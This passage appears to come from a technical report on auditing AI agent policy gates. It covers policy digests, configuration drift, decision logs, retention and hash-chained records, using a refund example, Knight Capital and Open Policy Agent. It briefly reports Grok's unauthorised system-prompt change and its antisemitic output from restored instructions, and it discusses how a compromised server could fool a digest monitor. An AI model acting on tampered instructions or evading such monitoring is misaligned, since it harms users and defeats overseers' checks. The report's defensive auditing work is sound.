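A container image digest identifies the finished package. It is a hash of a list of the hashes of the package's parts, much like Farley's construction. Unlike the tag 1.0.0, the digest always refers to the same content. But an archive can record when each file last changed, so two packages built from the same rules may have different digests.

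A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same bytes. An auditor could then check that a bundle came from the approved commit by building it herself, with the same build tool version and optimisation level, and comparing its hash with the one in the decision record. If the build isn't reproducible, she has to trust whoever built the bundle, or compare the rules by other means.

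Automated gates for software releases already record policies in this way. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, has a format for recording that a package passed a policy check. SLSA's *Verification Summary* requires an identifier for the policy but only recommends a digest of the exact version. The policy digest is also optional in Farley's format. One product records a SHA-256 digest of the policy's content with each result, according to Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate*.

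Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes a different design, in which each record contains the policy itself, so an auditor needs no separate archive of policies. The extra storage this requires grows with the number of decisions. For a gate that makes a million decisions a day under a 10-kilobyte policy, copies of the policy would take up about 10 gigabytes a day, while 64-character digests would take up 64 megabytes. Oracle's tool checks software components, which probably requires far fewer decisions than checking every action of an agent.

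### Publishing and keeping old versions

A company that records only digests must make sure an auditor can find the matching files. In Farley's scheme, the company publishes each policy on its own website at an address that ends in the digest. The published file contains the name, hash and full text of every policy file.

For the $800 refund, the auditor would take the digest from the decision record and download the file at that address. She would hash each text, rebuild the list, hash the list and compare the result with the digest. If they matched, she could read the limit in the rule. She could use a copy from the website or any other source without having to trust it, because an altered copy would fail the comparison.

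Farley also says that software checking a policy digest must compare it with the policy currently in force. This makes sense when someone presents a receipt as proof of a current permission. In an audit months later, a mismatch may mean only that the company has since changed its policy, so the auditor needs to know which policy was in force at the time.

Publishing the refund rule would tell every customer how much the agent can refund without a manager. The draft also allows a company to deliver the files privately. But publishing only the digest may not keep the limit secret, because someone who knew the rest of the text could hash the rule with every limit from $1 to $10,000 and see which one matched.

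Old versions can disappear even if nobody means to hide them. After the Trivy attack, StepSecurity found that all the version tags of setup-trivy except v0.2.6 were gone, so a log that names another tag no longer leads to any code. A digest would still identify a copy of the code, but only if somebody had kept one.

A company therefore has to keep each policy for as long as any record cites it. By default, KYA keeps evidence for at least six years under the EU's data protection law, seven under its AI Act and 25 for NATO classified material. These are Quadri's settings, and the law may require different periods. If the company kept its refund records for seven years, it would have to keep the $500 rule for seven years after the last decision made under it. One server was still using the rule at 14:03, after it had been replaced, so the seven years would start later than the official change.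 If the company went back to the $500 limit, the period would start again.

Deleting policies by age would be a mistake for the same reason. A rule that nobody has changed for eight years would be among the first deleted, even though the gate may have cited it this morning.

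## Keeping the running rules the same as the approved rules

An auditor can use an archive of old policies to find out which rules existed, but not which of them a server was running. Deployment drift is a difference between the approved rules and the running rules. Even if engineers coded the written policy perfectly, drift can arise after approval when a server misses an update, someone edits a live system, or an old file comes back into use.

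### Declared state and actual state

Engineers who run cloud servers face the same problem, and many control it with infrastructure-as-code. They write files that declare which servers should exist and how they should be configured, and a tool makes the servers match. The leading tool is Terraform, whose market share Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) put at 62% in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*.

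A Terraform file for the two servers that run the refund gate might contain this:

```
resource "aws_instance" "refund_gate" {
  count         = 2
  ami           = "ami-123"
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
}
```

It declares two servers that start from the disk image `ami-123` and have the size `t2.micro`. It does not list the steps for creating them. The tool works those out in a control loop:

1. Read the declared state from the files.
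2. Read the actual state by asking the cloud provider about each server.
3. Compare the two.
4. Change the servers to match the files, or change the files to match the servers.

`terraform plan` carries out the first three steps and lists the changes that would restore the declared state. `terraform apply` then makes those changes. To keep a change someone made by hand, an engineer has to write it into the files before running `apply`.

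The comparison covers only the resources in Terraform's own records, because cloud providers keep no single list of everything a customer runs. The plan shows when someone has enlarged one of the two gate servers by hand, but not when someone has started a third server with a different refund rule.

The choice in the fourth step matters most in an emergency. Suppose the approved refund limit is $500. At two in the morning, fraudsters find a way to trick the agent, and the engineer on call lowers the limit to $50 directly on the servers. Compare this with an employee who quietly raises the limit to $5,000:

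| | Emergency cut to $50 | Unapproved rise to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the declared state | The limit returns to $500 and the fraud resumes | The unapproved limit disappears |
| Adopt the change | The protection stays, perhaps long after the fraud has ended | The unapproved limit becomes the official one |

The tool can't distinguish the two changes, since each is a number that differs from the file. Someone has to find out who made the change and why before choosing.

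### Why engineers bypass the files

Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found three common reasons for changing systems outside the files. During an incident, engineers use whatever is fastest. When they tune performance, they may try many settings, and clicking a button is easier than writing and deploying code for every trial. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or temporary dashboards. In each case the change is legitimate, and drift occurs because nobody copies it back into the files. The interviews don't show how often each reason applies.

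The researchers built NSync to do the copying. Every change, whether from Terraform, a website or a script, ends up as a call to the cloud provider's programming interface, and providers log these calls. NSync uses these logs, first discarding calls that only read information. A language model labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and fixed rules then remove operations that left nothing behind, such as starting a server and then deleting it. Finally, an AI agent edits the Terraform files to match the remaining operations. Testing on the live system would alter it, so the agent checks its edits with a read-only report of the differences that are left.

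To test NSync, Yang and colleagues made 372 changes to five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from AWS's guides to routine operations. An edit counted as correct if Terraform, run with the new files, would leave the changed system as it was, although it could still add new resources to its records. NSync succeeded on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent using the same language model. With three attempts, at least one was correct in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the general-purpose agent. The first-attempt figure is the better guide for a company that would run the tool once and accept the result.

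These figures measure how accurately NSync copies a change, not whether anyone should have kept it. NSync is designed to copy every change it detects into the files, and Yang and colleagues leave the question of which changes to reverse to future work. The general-purpose agent sometimes failed because it concluded that reapplying the old files would fix the drift. That was an error in this test, but it would be the right repair for the employee's $5,000 limit, which NSync would instead write into the official file.

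NSync also treats account details as noise and removes timestamps before the analysis. An auditor would want both, because they help show who changed the limit and when. A company that used such a tool on its policies would need to keep the original log and have a person approve each edit.

### When the checking tools are wrong

The comparison in the control loop is only as accurate as the reading of the actual state. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks whether a server is up by sending a signal to the address on its list. If the network has since given that address to another machine, that machine responds, the tool reports no error, and the agent concludes that the server is healthy.

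RIVA is a system of two AI agents that tries to avoid such mistakes. One agent picks a property from the specification, such as "this server is reachable", and judges the evidence. The other runs the checks. The first agent must have results from K different checks of the same property before it reaches a conclusion, on the theory that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in a cloud application. To simulate a faulty tool, they made either the log reader or the metrics reader return an empty result. The table gives the share of tasks that each system solved:

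| | All tools working | Log reader faulty | Metrics reader faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a second check helped, and it seems to matter more than dividing the work between two agents. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to that division, but RIVA with K = 1 also has two agents and did no better than a single agent. With K = 3 the system solved nothing, because the benchmark rarely offers three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

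It is less clear that RIVA's advantage comes from coping with faulty tools. The faults barely affected the single agent's average, and RIVA with K = 2 did better with a broken tool than with working ones. It may have done better because empty logs leave an agent with less text to misread, which is how the paper explains a similar result for the single agent. The tasks also cover faults in general, so they test drift detection only indirectly. Even at its best, RIVA failed on almost half of them.

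### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after one of its servers missed an update. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

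Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

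A technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

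Likewise, the answer to an $800 refund request depended on which of the two servers received it. Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

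Engineers made the failure worse when they tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. All eight servers probably had matching code by then. A monitor that only compared the servers with one another would have reported a problem before the market opened but not during the worst of the failure. To detect the problem at both times, a monitor has to compare each server with the approved version.

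Restoring an old version can also be unsafe if the requests have changed since it was last used. Suppose an old refund rule read amounts in cents, with a limit of 50,000, and a new one reads dollars, with a limit of 500. If engineers restore the old rule while the agent still sends dollars, the gate will allow refunds of up to $50,000, even though both rules were correct when the managers approved them.

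According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. That seems right for the missed server, but the untested code would have remained, and another mistake could have activated it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Published prompts and deployed prompts

The same problem affects the text that instructs a language model. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to users of the social network X with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had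 made the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes an xAI post saying that the company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. By November, the collection included prompts for the bot on X, two Grok models and a feature that explains posts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The same review found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading models.

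A company's published prompt may differ from the one it is running. Two months after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said an update to other code had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of those instructions described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Anyone who relied on that history would have had the wrong instructions for those 16 hours.

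Willison recommended that the public collection update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, instead of by hand, which would have reduced the risk of a forgotten update. It might not have caught the July failure, because the old instructions came in through other code and perhaps bypassed the prompt file. To catch that, the software would have to compute a digest of the full instructions just before sending them to the model.

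Outsiders have few ways to check whether the running rules match the approved ones. A user can ask a chatbot for its prompt, but Willison noted that one apparent copy of Grok 4 Heavy's prompt might have come from a web search for another model's prompt. Dates in a public collection are also weak evidence, because Git lets an author choose the date of a commit. Willison (2026) did this openly to turn Anthropic's published prompts into a browsable history. In July 2025, members of Congress were still asking xAI which checks it had introduced after the May incident, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

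### Monitoring a gate

Drift in a gate's rules should be easier to detect than drift in a whole cloud system, because comparing two digests requires no interpretation. Each server computes a digest of its rules as it loads them and sends it to a monitor, which compares it with the approved digest. Hashing the file on disk is not enough, because a server may have downloaded new rules without switching to them.

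The approved digest should be stored where the people who deploy rules cannot edit it. Otherwise, someone who evades review could change the rules and the digest together. The monitor also needs a list of every server that can approve a refund, compiled from a source other than the servers' own reports. The payment system could supply this list, because it can identify the machines that send it approvals.

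During a rollout, two digests are legitimate for a while. Suppose the managers had approved the rise from $500 to $1,000 and given the engineers five minutes to complete it:

| Time | Server A | Server B | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | $500 | $500 | accepts both digests until 14:05 |
| 14:01 | $1,000 | $500 | records that A has switched |
| 14:03 | $1,000 | $500 | no alarm; A allows the $800 refund |
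| 14:05 | $1,000 | $500 | raises an alarm and takes B out of service |
| 14:09 | $1,000 | $1,000 | records that B has switched and returns it to service |

With this record and the server's name, the auditor could tell which limit applied to the $800 refund, and also to the $300 refund, even though both limits allow it. The servers' clocks may not be accurate enough to show which limit applied to decisions made within a few seconds of a switch. For each version of an agent's definition, KYA, the governance system for agents, stores both the time of the change reported by the software and the time the database received it. Quadri notes that a gap between the two can reveal a delay, a wrong clock or a backdated entry. Storing both times would work for rollout records too.

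A monitor that checks servers' digests at intervals can miss a brief change. If it checks every 60 seconds and someone installs different rules for 15 seconds, the chance of detecting them is 15/60, or one in four. So servers should also report every time they load new rules. A server that stops reporting needs attention as much as one with the wrong digest. Unlike Knight's emails, the alarm has to reach someone whose job is to respond.

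A faulty or compromised server could report the approved digest while running different rules. One remedy, suggested by RIVA's second check, is for the monitor to send each server a test request for an $800 refund, marked so that no money moves. A server with the $500 limit should deny it, and one with the $1,000 limit should allow it. The test can't prove that the rest of the rules are right, and a malicious server might recognise it, but a server that has missed an update would fail it.

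Retired rules should not stay where an engine can load them. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years when it started trading, and Grok's old instructions also came back from code that xAI had left in place. The company should keep its archive of old rules somewhere the gate cannot read.

Emergency changes need a faster route to approval, or engineers will bypass the slow one. The engineer who cuts the refund limit to $50 could publish the change as a new policy with its own digest, her name, a reason and an expiry date. The monitor would then accept that digest until the expiry date, and the control loop would not undo the fix on its next run.

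Whether an emergency rule should end automatically at its expiry date depends on whether it raised or lowered the limit. If it raised the limit, the gate could safely return to $500 by itself. If it lowered the limit, an automatic return might let the fraud resume, so the gate should keep the $50 limit and alert a manager. KYA similarly lets customers make the default weights in its risk scores stricter but not looser. It also marks an agent's approval as expired once the review date has passed, which adds 20 points to a risk score of up to 100. The higher score makes the lapse visible, but by default an agent needs explicit approval only at 85 points or more, so an agent whose approval has expired may keep running.

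### Human oversight on paper and in practice

The gate can work differently from what the managers approved even when every digest matches. For example, KYA includes the human oversight setting in the hash of an agent's definition, so it detects when an engineer changes the setting from "hybrid", a mixture of human and automatic control, to fully autonomous. If people stop taking part while the setting is still "hybrid", the hash stays the same, so KYA can't detect the problem from it.

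Each time an agent runs, KYA records the configured form of oversight and the form that was in effect. It compares the configured form with the pattern over many runs. Quadri gives the hypothetical example of an agent set to "hybrid" that runs autonomously 90% of the time, and regards this as a gap under the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Quadri does not report how often the check finds such a gap in real use.

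In the refund system, the gap could arise outside the gate. Suppose the gate escalates every refund above $500, as the policy requires, but the software that shows these requests to managers approves any that nobody answers within ten minutes. On a busy day, most large refunds would go through without a manager's review. The gate's rules and their digest would be unchanged, and its log would correctly record "escalate" each time. To find the problem, the company would have to count how many escalated refunds a person had decided.

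Such a count needs a standard for comparison. "Hybrid" does not specify how often a person should step in, so 90% autonomous operation might be a failure for one agent and what the managers intended for another. The refund policy is stricter. It requires a manager to approve every refund above $500, so a single automatic approval above that amount would break it. The count would still include approvals from a manager who approves 200 requests in a minute without reading them.

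## What a decision record must contain

The auditor can use a rollout log to find which rules server A was running at 14:03. To rerun the decision on the $800 refund, she also needs the request, the reference data and any outside answers. Only the gate has all of these when the decision is made. A decision record is the stored account of one decision, and the decision log is the ordered collection of these records.

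### A log event for the $800 refund

The event for the $800 refund could look like the one below in Open Policy Agent's documented format. It assumes that someone has added a fraud check to the refund rule. The long identifier is shortened, and the last field is simplified.

```
{
  "labels": {"app": "refund-gate", "server": "A", "version": "v1.19.0"},
  "decision_id": "4ca636c1…",
  "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "v3"}},
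  "path": "refunds/allow",
  "input": {"action": "refund", "agent": "support-7",
            "order": 7731, "amount": 800},
  "result": true,
  "requested_by": "10.0.0.12:59943",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:03:00Z",
  "nd_builtin_cache": {
    "http.send": {"fraud-service/score?order=7731": {"score": 12}}
  }
}
```

| Field | Content | Term in d = E(P, D, x, n) |
|---|---|---|
| `labels` | names for this copy of OPA, and its release number | E, without its settings |
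| `bundles` | name and revision of each bundle | P and D, by label only |
| `path` | the rule that the caller queried | x |
| `input` | the request | x |
| `nd_builtin_cache` | answers from clocks and outside services | n |
| `result` | the answer that the caller received | d |
| `timestamp` | the time of the decision | none |
| `decision_id`, `requested_by` | an identifier for the decision, and the caller's address | none |

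`path` counts as part of the request because one set of rules can answer several queries. If the refund package also had a rule that produced an explanation for the customer, the caller could query `refunds/reason` with the same input and get a different result.

The timestamp cannot replace n, even when a rule depends only on the time. If refunds stopped at 17:00, the rule might read the clock just before 17:00 and OPA might timestamp the event just after.

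Engineers can easily fill the gap in E by adding their own labels when they start the server, including a digest of the configuration file. The gap in P and D is harder to fill because a bundle's entry has no field other than the revision, according to Open Policy Agent's *package logs*. A publisher who wants a digest in every event can use it as the revision, but she has to compute it from the rules and data without the manifest file. The manifest holds the revision, so if it were hashed too, writing the digest into it would change the digest.

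OPA can also list the identifiers of the rules that succeeded, if engineers have assigned them. Using the written policy's clause numbers as identifiers would link each event to its clause. However, like a version label, an identifier can stay the same when the limit in the rule changes.

### Answers from clocks and outside services

The `nd` in `nd_builtin_cache` stands for "non-deterministic". The field holds each function's name, arguments and result, so an auditor's software can use the stored fraud score of 12 instead of contacting the fraud service again.

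OPA leaves this option off by default, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*. Even when it is on, the stored answers may not reach the log. OPA sends events in compressed batches of at most 32,768 bytes by default. If an event with stored answers doesn't fit, OPA removes all the stored answers and sends the rest of the event. The documentation explains that an answer from `http.send` can be almost any length.

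An event shortened by removing the stored answers from outside calls looks complete, because the documented format has no field to record the removal. An auditor who finds no stored answers can't tell whether the rule made no outside calls, the option was off or the answers were too long. If a fraud service returned a ten-page report with each score, the orders with the longest reports might be impossible to replay.

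The company could avoid the problem by having the calling software fetch the score and send it in `input`. The score would then be part of x, which OPA logs by default, but the gate would have to rely on the caller to send the right score.

### Masked and missing events

Companies often need to remove passwords or personal data from an event before it leaves the server. OPA does this with masking rules, also written in Rego, which can erase or replace parts of the request, the result or the stored answers from outside sources. They can't alter the bundle's revision or the timestamp. The event lists which fields OPA erased and which it replaced, so an auditor should check these lists before attempting a replay.

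The refund rule never reads the customer's name, so erasing it would not affect the replay, but erasing the amount would change the result to a denial. Replacing a value can cause errors that are harder to notice. If a mask rounded amounts to the nearest $1,000, a $1,400 request would become $1,000, and the replay would allow a refund that the gate had denied.

A rule may have to check an access token, but a log should not contain one. Styra's *Overview* describes a workaround that masks the token and puts its decoded contents in a separate field. During a replay, Styra's software sets a flag that makes the policy read that field instead. In Styra's example, the policy verifies the token's signature for live requests but not for replays, so a request that the gate denied because of a forged token could pass on replay.

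Engineers can also configure OPA to discard whole events. One example in the documentation drops every event in which a particular rule returned true. This saves storage if most requests are routine, but using it for `refunds/allow` would discard the record of the $800 refund and keep only the denials.

Engineers can set a rate limit in OPA, which then drops any events above a maximum number per second, regardless of their content. The limit takes effect when a gate is unusually busy, which may be when an agent has gone wrong. Knight Capital's failure led to about 1,500 trades a second. With a limit of 500 events a second, a log of a similar failure would lack about two thirds of the decisions.

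Open Policy Agent (OPA) holds decision events in memory between uploads, which are 5 to 10 minutes apart by default. An older report on GitHub, *Decision Log fault tolerance*, points out that a crash destroys the events still in memory, so one crash could lose up to ten minutes of decisions. The standard buffer has no size limit, so a long outage of the log service could use up the server's memory and cause such a crash. An alternative buffer holds a fixed number of events and drops the oldest when it is full. OPA lists the default as 10,000 events, although the same entry also mentions 100. With room for 10,000 events and ten minutes between uploads, the buffer would overflow at more than about 17 decisions a second.

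### Recording the policy or reconstructing it

A gate can write the policy digest into the record when it makes the decision. For the $800 refund, server A would record the digest of the $1,000 rule.

The digest has to come from the rules that the engine evaluated. If each server looked up the current digest in a central registry when writing its log, server B would record the digest of the $1,000 rule at 14:03 while still applying the $500 rule.

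Another design leaves the policy out of the record and works it out later. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* is a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of programs for controlling AI agents. It describes a "Decision BOM", named after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. The software assembles one in four steps:

1. Search the audit log for events up to five seconds before or after the decision that have the same trace identifier (shared by all the steps in handling one request) or the same agent identifier.
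2. Look up the agent's trust score at the time.
3. Look up any policy evaluations stored under the trace identifier, and the policies that were active at the time.
4. Add the technical trace of the request.

The lookup of active policies takes a time as its only argument, with no way to specify a server. Suppose that the policy store counts the $1,000 rule as active from 14:00, when the engineers published it, and that the log contains no policy version. At 14:03, the two designs would give these answers:

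| Request | Digest in the record | Policy reconstructed from the time |
|---|---|---|
| $800 to server A, allowed | $1,000 rule | $1,000 rule, which is correct |
| $800 to server B, denied | $500 rule | $1,000 rule, which is wrong and conflicts with the denial |
| $300 to server B, allowed | $500 rule | $1,000 rule, which is wrong, but nothing reveals the error |

The auditor would notice a contradiction in the second row, though she might blame the engine. She would have no reason to look further in the third. If the store instead counted the new rule as active from 14:09, when the last server switched, both rows for server B would be correct, but the $800 refund from server A would appear to violate a $500 limit.

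By default, OPA checks for a new bundle every 60 to 120 seconds, so two healthy servers can run different policy versions for up to about two minutes after every release.

The five-second window can also mix up decisions. If the agent asked server A for one refund at 14:03:00 and server B for another at 14:03:04, a search by agent identifier would return events for both. A search by trace identifier would separate them if each refund had its own trace.

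Microsoft requires every item in a Decision BOM to carry a confidence score and a mark showing whether the software observed or inferred the value. A careful auditor could therefore see that the policy was inferred. The completeness score is less useful here because it measures only the share of five required items that have a value: the agent's identity, its trust score, the rules evaluated, the type of action and the outcome. A BOM that named the wrong refund rule could still score 100%.

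Reconstruction works better if the records identify the policy. One type of audit entry in Microsoft's draft has an optional field for the policy version, intended to expose a silent return to an older policy. If the gate recorded the policy's digest in that field, nobody would have to infer the version from the time of the decision. The reconstruction could then add information a single gate lacks, such as how the agent's trust score had changed. For old decisions without a digest, the rollout log would be the next best source.

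### What an auditor can learn from the record

Replay is only one use of a record. Chernov compared the records of Brain API, the prototype that selects among an agent's options, with entries in an ordinary admission log, each of which stores one proposed change and the verdict on it. The comparison used six questions that an auditor without access to the engine or the policies might ask. In the table, an "option" is a service or configuration that Brain API could choose.

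| Question | Brain API's record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | yes | yes |
| Which option did the system use? | yes | no |
| What else did it consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | yes | yes |
| Was there an option that complied with the policy? | yes | no |
| Can someone derive the decision again and check it? | yes | no |

The score of six to two reflects the systems' tasks more than the quality of their logs. Three of the questions concern a choice among options, which neither an admission controller nor the refund gate makes. The gate receives one refund and allows or denies it. None of the questions covers the exact text of the policy.

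Chernov regards the last question as the strongest because answering it takes no judgement. For each of ten decisions, software read the recorded verdicts, picked the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy, and compared it with the option Brain API had chosen. The two options matched in all ten cases.

This check shows that the choice follows from the recorded verdicts, but it doesn't rerun the policy, so it can't show that the verdicts were right. Suppose the refund system could return $800 to the customer's card or give it as store credit, and a faulty rule denied the card payment. The record would contain "card: denied, store credit: allowed, chosen: store credit", and the check would pass. Before Chernov corrected the handling of exemptions, Brain API returned five wrong verdicts, and choices based on those would have passed too. The ten test cases were also easy, because each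 seems to have offered one compliant option and one noncompliant option, which left nothing to rank.

Brain API's records would not be enough for a full replay. They contain no context, such as the region or the cost limit at the time, and give only an identifier for the original goal. The policy's version, a label such as "v1.0", appears only in the text that explains a rejection, so the records apparently omit the version of any policy that rejected nothing.

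*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a broader record. It contains the decision, the policy clauses involved, links to related records, and the chain of people and agents through which the acting agent received its authority. It also shows whether each system that had to enforce the decision did so, which an OPA event does not. A seal protects the record against later changes.

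Tallam writes that anyone who re-evaluates the recorded chain, action and clauses will get the same decision. However, the paper's decision procedure also uses the state of the session, such as whether the agent has already opened a confidential file, and the record, as defined, doesn't include that state. An auditor would have to reconstruct it from the agent's earlier records. She would also need the clauses that played no part in the decision, because without them she can't confirm that none of them should have blocked the action.

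### When the gate cannot write its log

If the log is unavailable, the gate can continue without a record or stop approving actions. Microsoft's draft requires it to continue. Logging must never delay a decision, so events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event. After five failed exports in a row, it stops trying for 60 seconds. At 50 events a second, 3,000 events would arrive during that pause, and the software would discard at least 1,976. The draft also requires the system to capture every event relevant to governance, which is impossible under these rules in a long outage. The software must count the events it discards, but the count doesn't show which decisions are missing.

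The commercial version of OPA can do the opposite. According to Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration*, an "unbuffered" gate sends no answer until it has written the decision to every configured destination. This is the slowest setting, and each destination adds a way for the gate to fail. If one log service is available 99.9% of the time, refunds will stop for about 9 hours a year. With two such services that fail independently, refunds will stop for about 17.5 hours a year. Engineers also have to avoid destinations that collect events into batches, because every answer would then wait for a batch to fill.

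Styra describes a buffer on the server's disk as slower than memory but safe when the service restarts. A failed disk would still destroy any events the server had not yet sent.

The better choice depends on how much harm an unrecorded action could do. During an outage, the company might allow refunds of up to $50 and hold larger ones until the log recovers. It also has to consider attackers who can disable the log, because they could stop all refunds if the gate waits for the log, or obtain unrecorded refunds if it doesn't.

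The company should be able to detect lost records. Tallam requires that an auditor be able to tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened. When decision logging is on, OPA returns the decision's identifier with its answer, and the payment system could store this identifier with each refund. If a refund's identifier were then missing from the decision log, the auditor would know that a record had been lost. An "allow" in the log with no matching refund may only mean that the answer never reached the caller or that the payment failed.

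An auditor can still narrow down what happened from an incomplete log. Suppose the event for one refund from server A is missing, but the rollout log shows that the server was applying the $1,000 limit. If the gate worked correctly, it approved no more than $1,000. Tallam tested this kind of reasoning on a thousand simulated workflows with some records removed, and the software never ruled out an action that had taken place. Real logs may be harder to interpret, because the simulated records all came from Tallam's own implementation.

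### Privacy and retention

A record that is good for replay may contain a lot of personal data. The company could keep two copies, a full one on a restricted local system for replays and a masked one in the service that engineers search every day. Styra's commercial software can produce both because it can apply a different mask to each destination.

Both copies need a retention period long enough for an audit. By default, Styra keeps archived events for 14 days and searchable events for three days. An auditor who asked about the $800 refund months later would find nothing unless the company had changed those settings or exported the events.

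A system can erase part of a record instead of deleting all of it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks who sent a request and whether that person may use the tool. The gateway encrypts sensitive data such as messages and tool arguments. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted data but keeps the rest of the row, including the decision and a hash of the content. The log still passes its integrity check because the hashes that protect it cover the content hash, not the encrypted data.

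If the refund gate recorded only a hash of each request, the company could still prove years later that it had allowed a request at 14:03, but it could not replay the decision from the record alone. The archived policy would show an auditor that the limit was $1,000, but not that the request was for $800. If the payment system still had an exact copy of the request, the auditor could hash it, check that the result matched the hash in the record, and replay the decision.

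The erasure is incomplete because someone could still recover the amount from the hash by trial and error, just as they could recover a secret refund limit from a policy digest. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the request before hashing it, storing that number with the encrypted data and erasing both together. The gateway also writes reasons for decisions into the log, and these can reveal what the company meant to erase. Kodathala gives the example `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, which includes the name of the file the agent tried to read.

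Erased data may also survive in backups. The gateway encrypts all sensitive data under one master key and keeps using that key after an erasure, so the key could presumably still decrypt a backup made before the erasure. Kodathala nevertheless calls the method "crypto-erasure" and writes that the cleared data become unrecoverable. If each record had its own key, the company could destroy that key and make every copy of the record unreadable, as long as no backup contained the key.

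If a company deletes whole records, the gaps in its log can look like tampering. Tallam proposes either keeping the cryptographic proofs for deleted records or accepting a date before which nobody can verify that the log is complete.

For many rules, the company can erase most of the personal data and still replay the decision. The original refund rule uses only the action, the agent and the amount, so the company could erase the customer's name and messages. The version with the fraud check also uses the fraud score. If that score counts as personal data and the company has to erase it, an auditor can no longer rerun the rule on its original inputs.

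## Protecting the record from alteration

Even a complete record of the $800 refund is useful only if nobody has changed it since server A wrote it. Someone who wanted to hide the refund could lower the logged amount to $400 or replace the digest of the $1,000 rule. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by storing in each record the hash of the record before it. Quadri traces the method to a 1997 paper by Bellare and Yee and a 1998 paper by Schneier and Kelsey.

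### A chain of three records

Suppose server A makes three decisions in a row. The hash of record i is

hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is SHA-256 and the content includes the request, the result and the policy digest. The first record has no predecessor, so its previous hash is empty. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of 64.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
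|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, $300, allow | empty | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, $800, allow | 5c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:06, $1,200, deny | a94b | 07d2 |

An auditor's software makes two checks on each record. It recomputes the record's own hash, and it compares the previous hash with the one stored in the record before. Someone who changes $800 to $400 in record 2 has to make three more changes to pass both checks:

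| Change | Check that then fails |
|---|---|
| The amount in record 2 | Record 2's own hash: the new content gives e316, but the record has a94b |
| Record 2's own hash, to e316 | The link: record 3 still has a94b as its previous hash |
| The previous hash in record 3, to e316 | Record 3's own hash: the new content gives 6b80, but the record has 07d2 |
| Record 3's own hash, to 6b80 | None |

Someone who alters a record must also rewrite every later record in the chain, but a computer can do that in seconds, even for a million records. The last hash then changes from 07d2 to 6b80, which is the only remaining evidence of the alteration. An auditor who noted 07d2 beforehand would see the difference, but one who first receives the log months later would not.

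Kodathala's gateway also numbers its records. Its checking software reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbers, a wrong hash for the previous record or a wrong hash for the record itself, which helps to distinguish a deleted record from an edited one.

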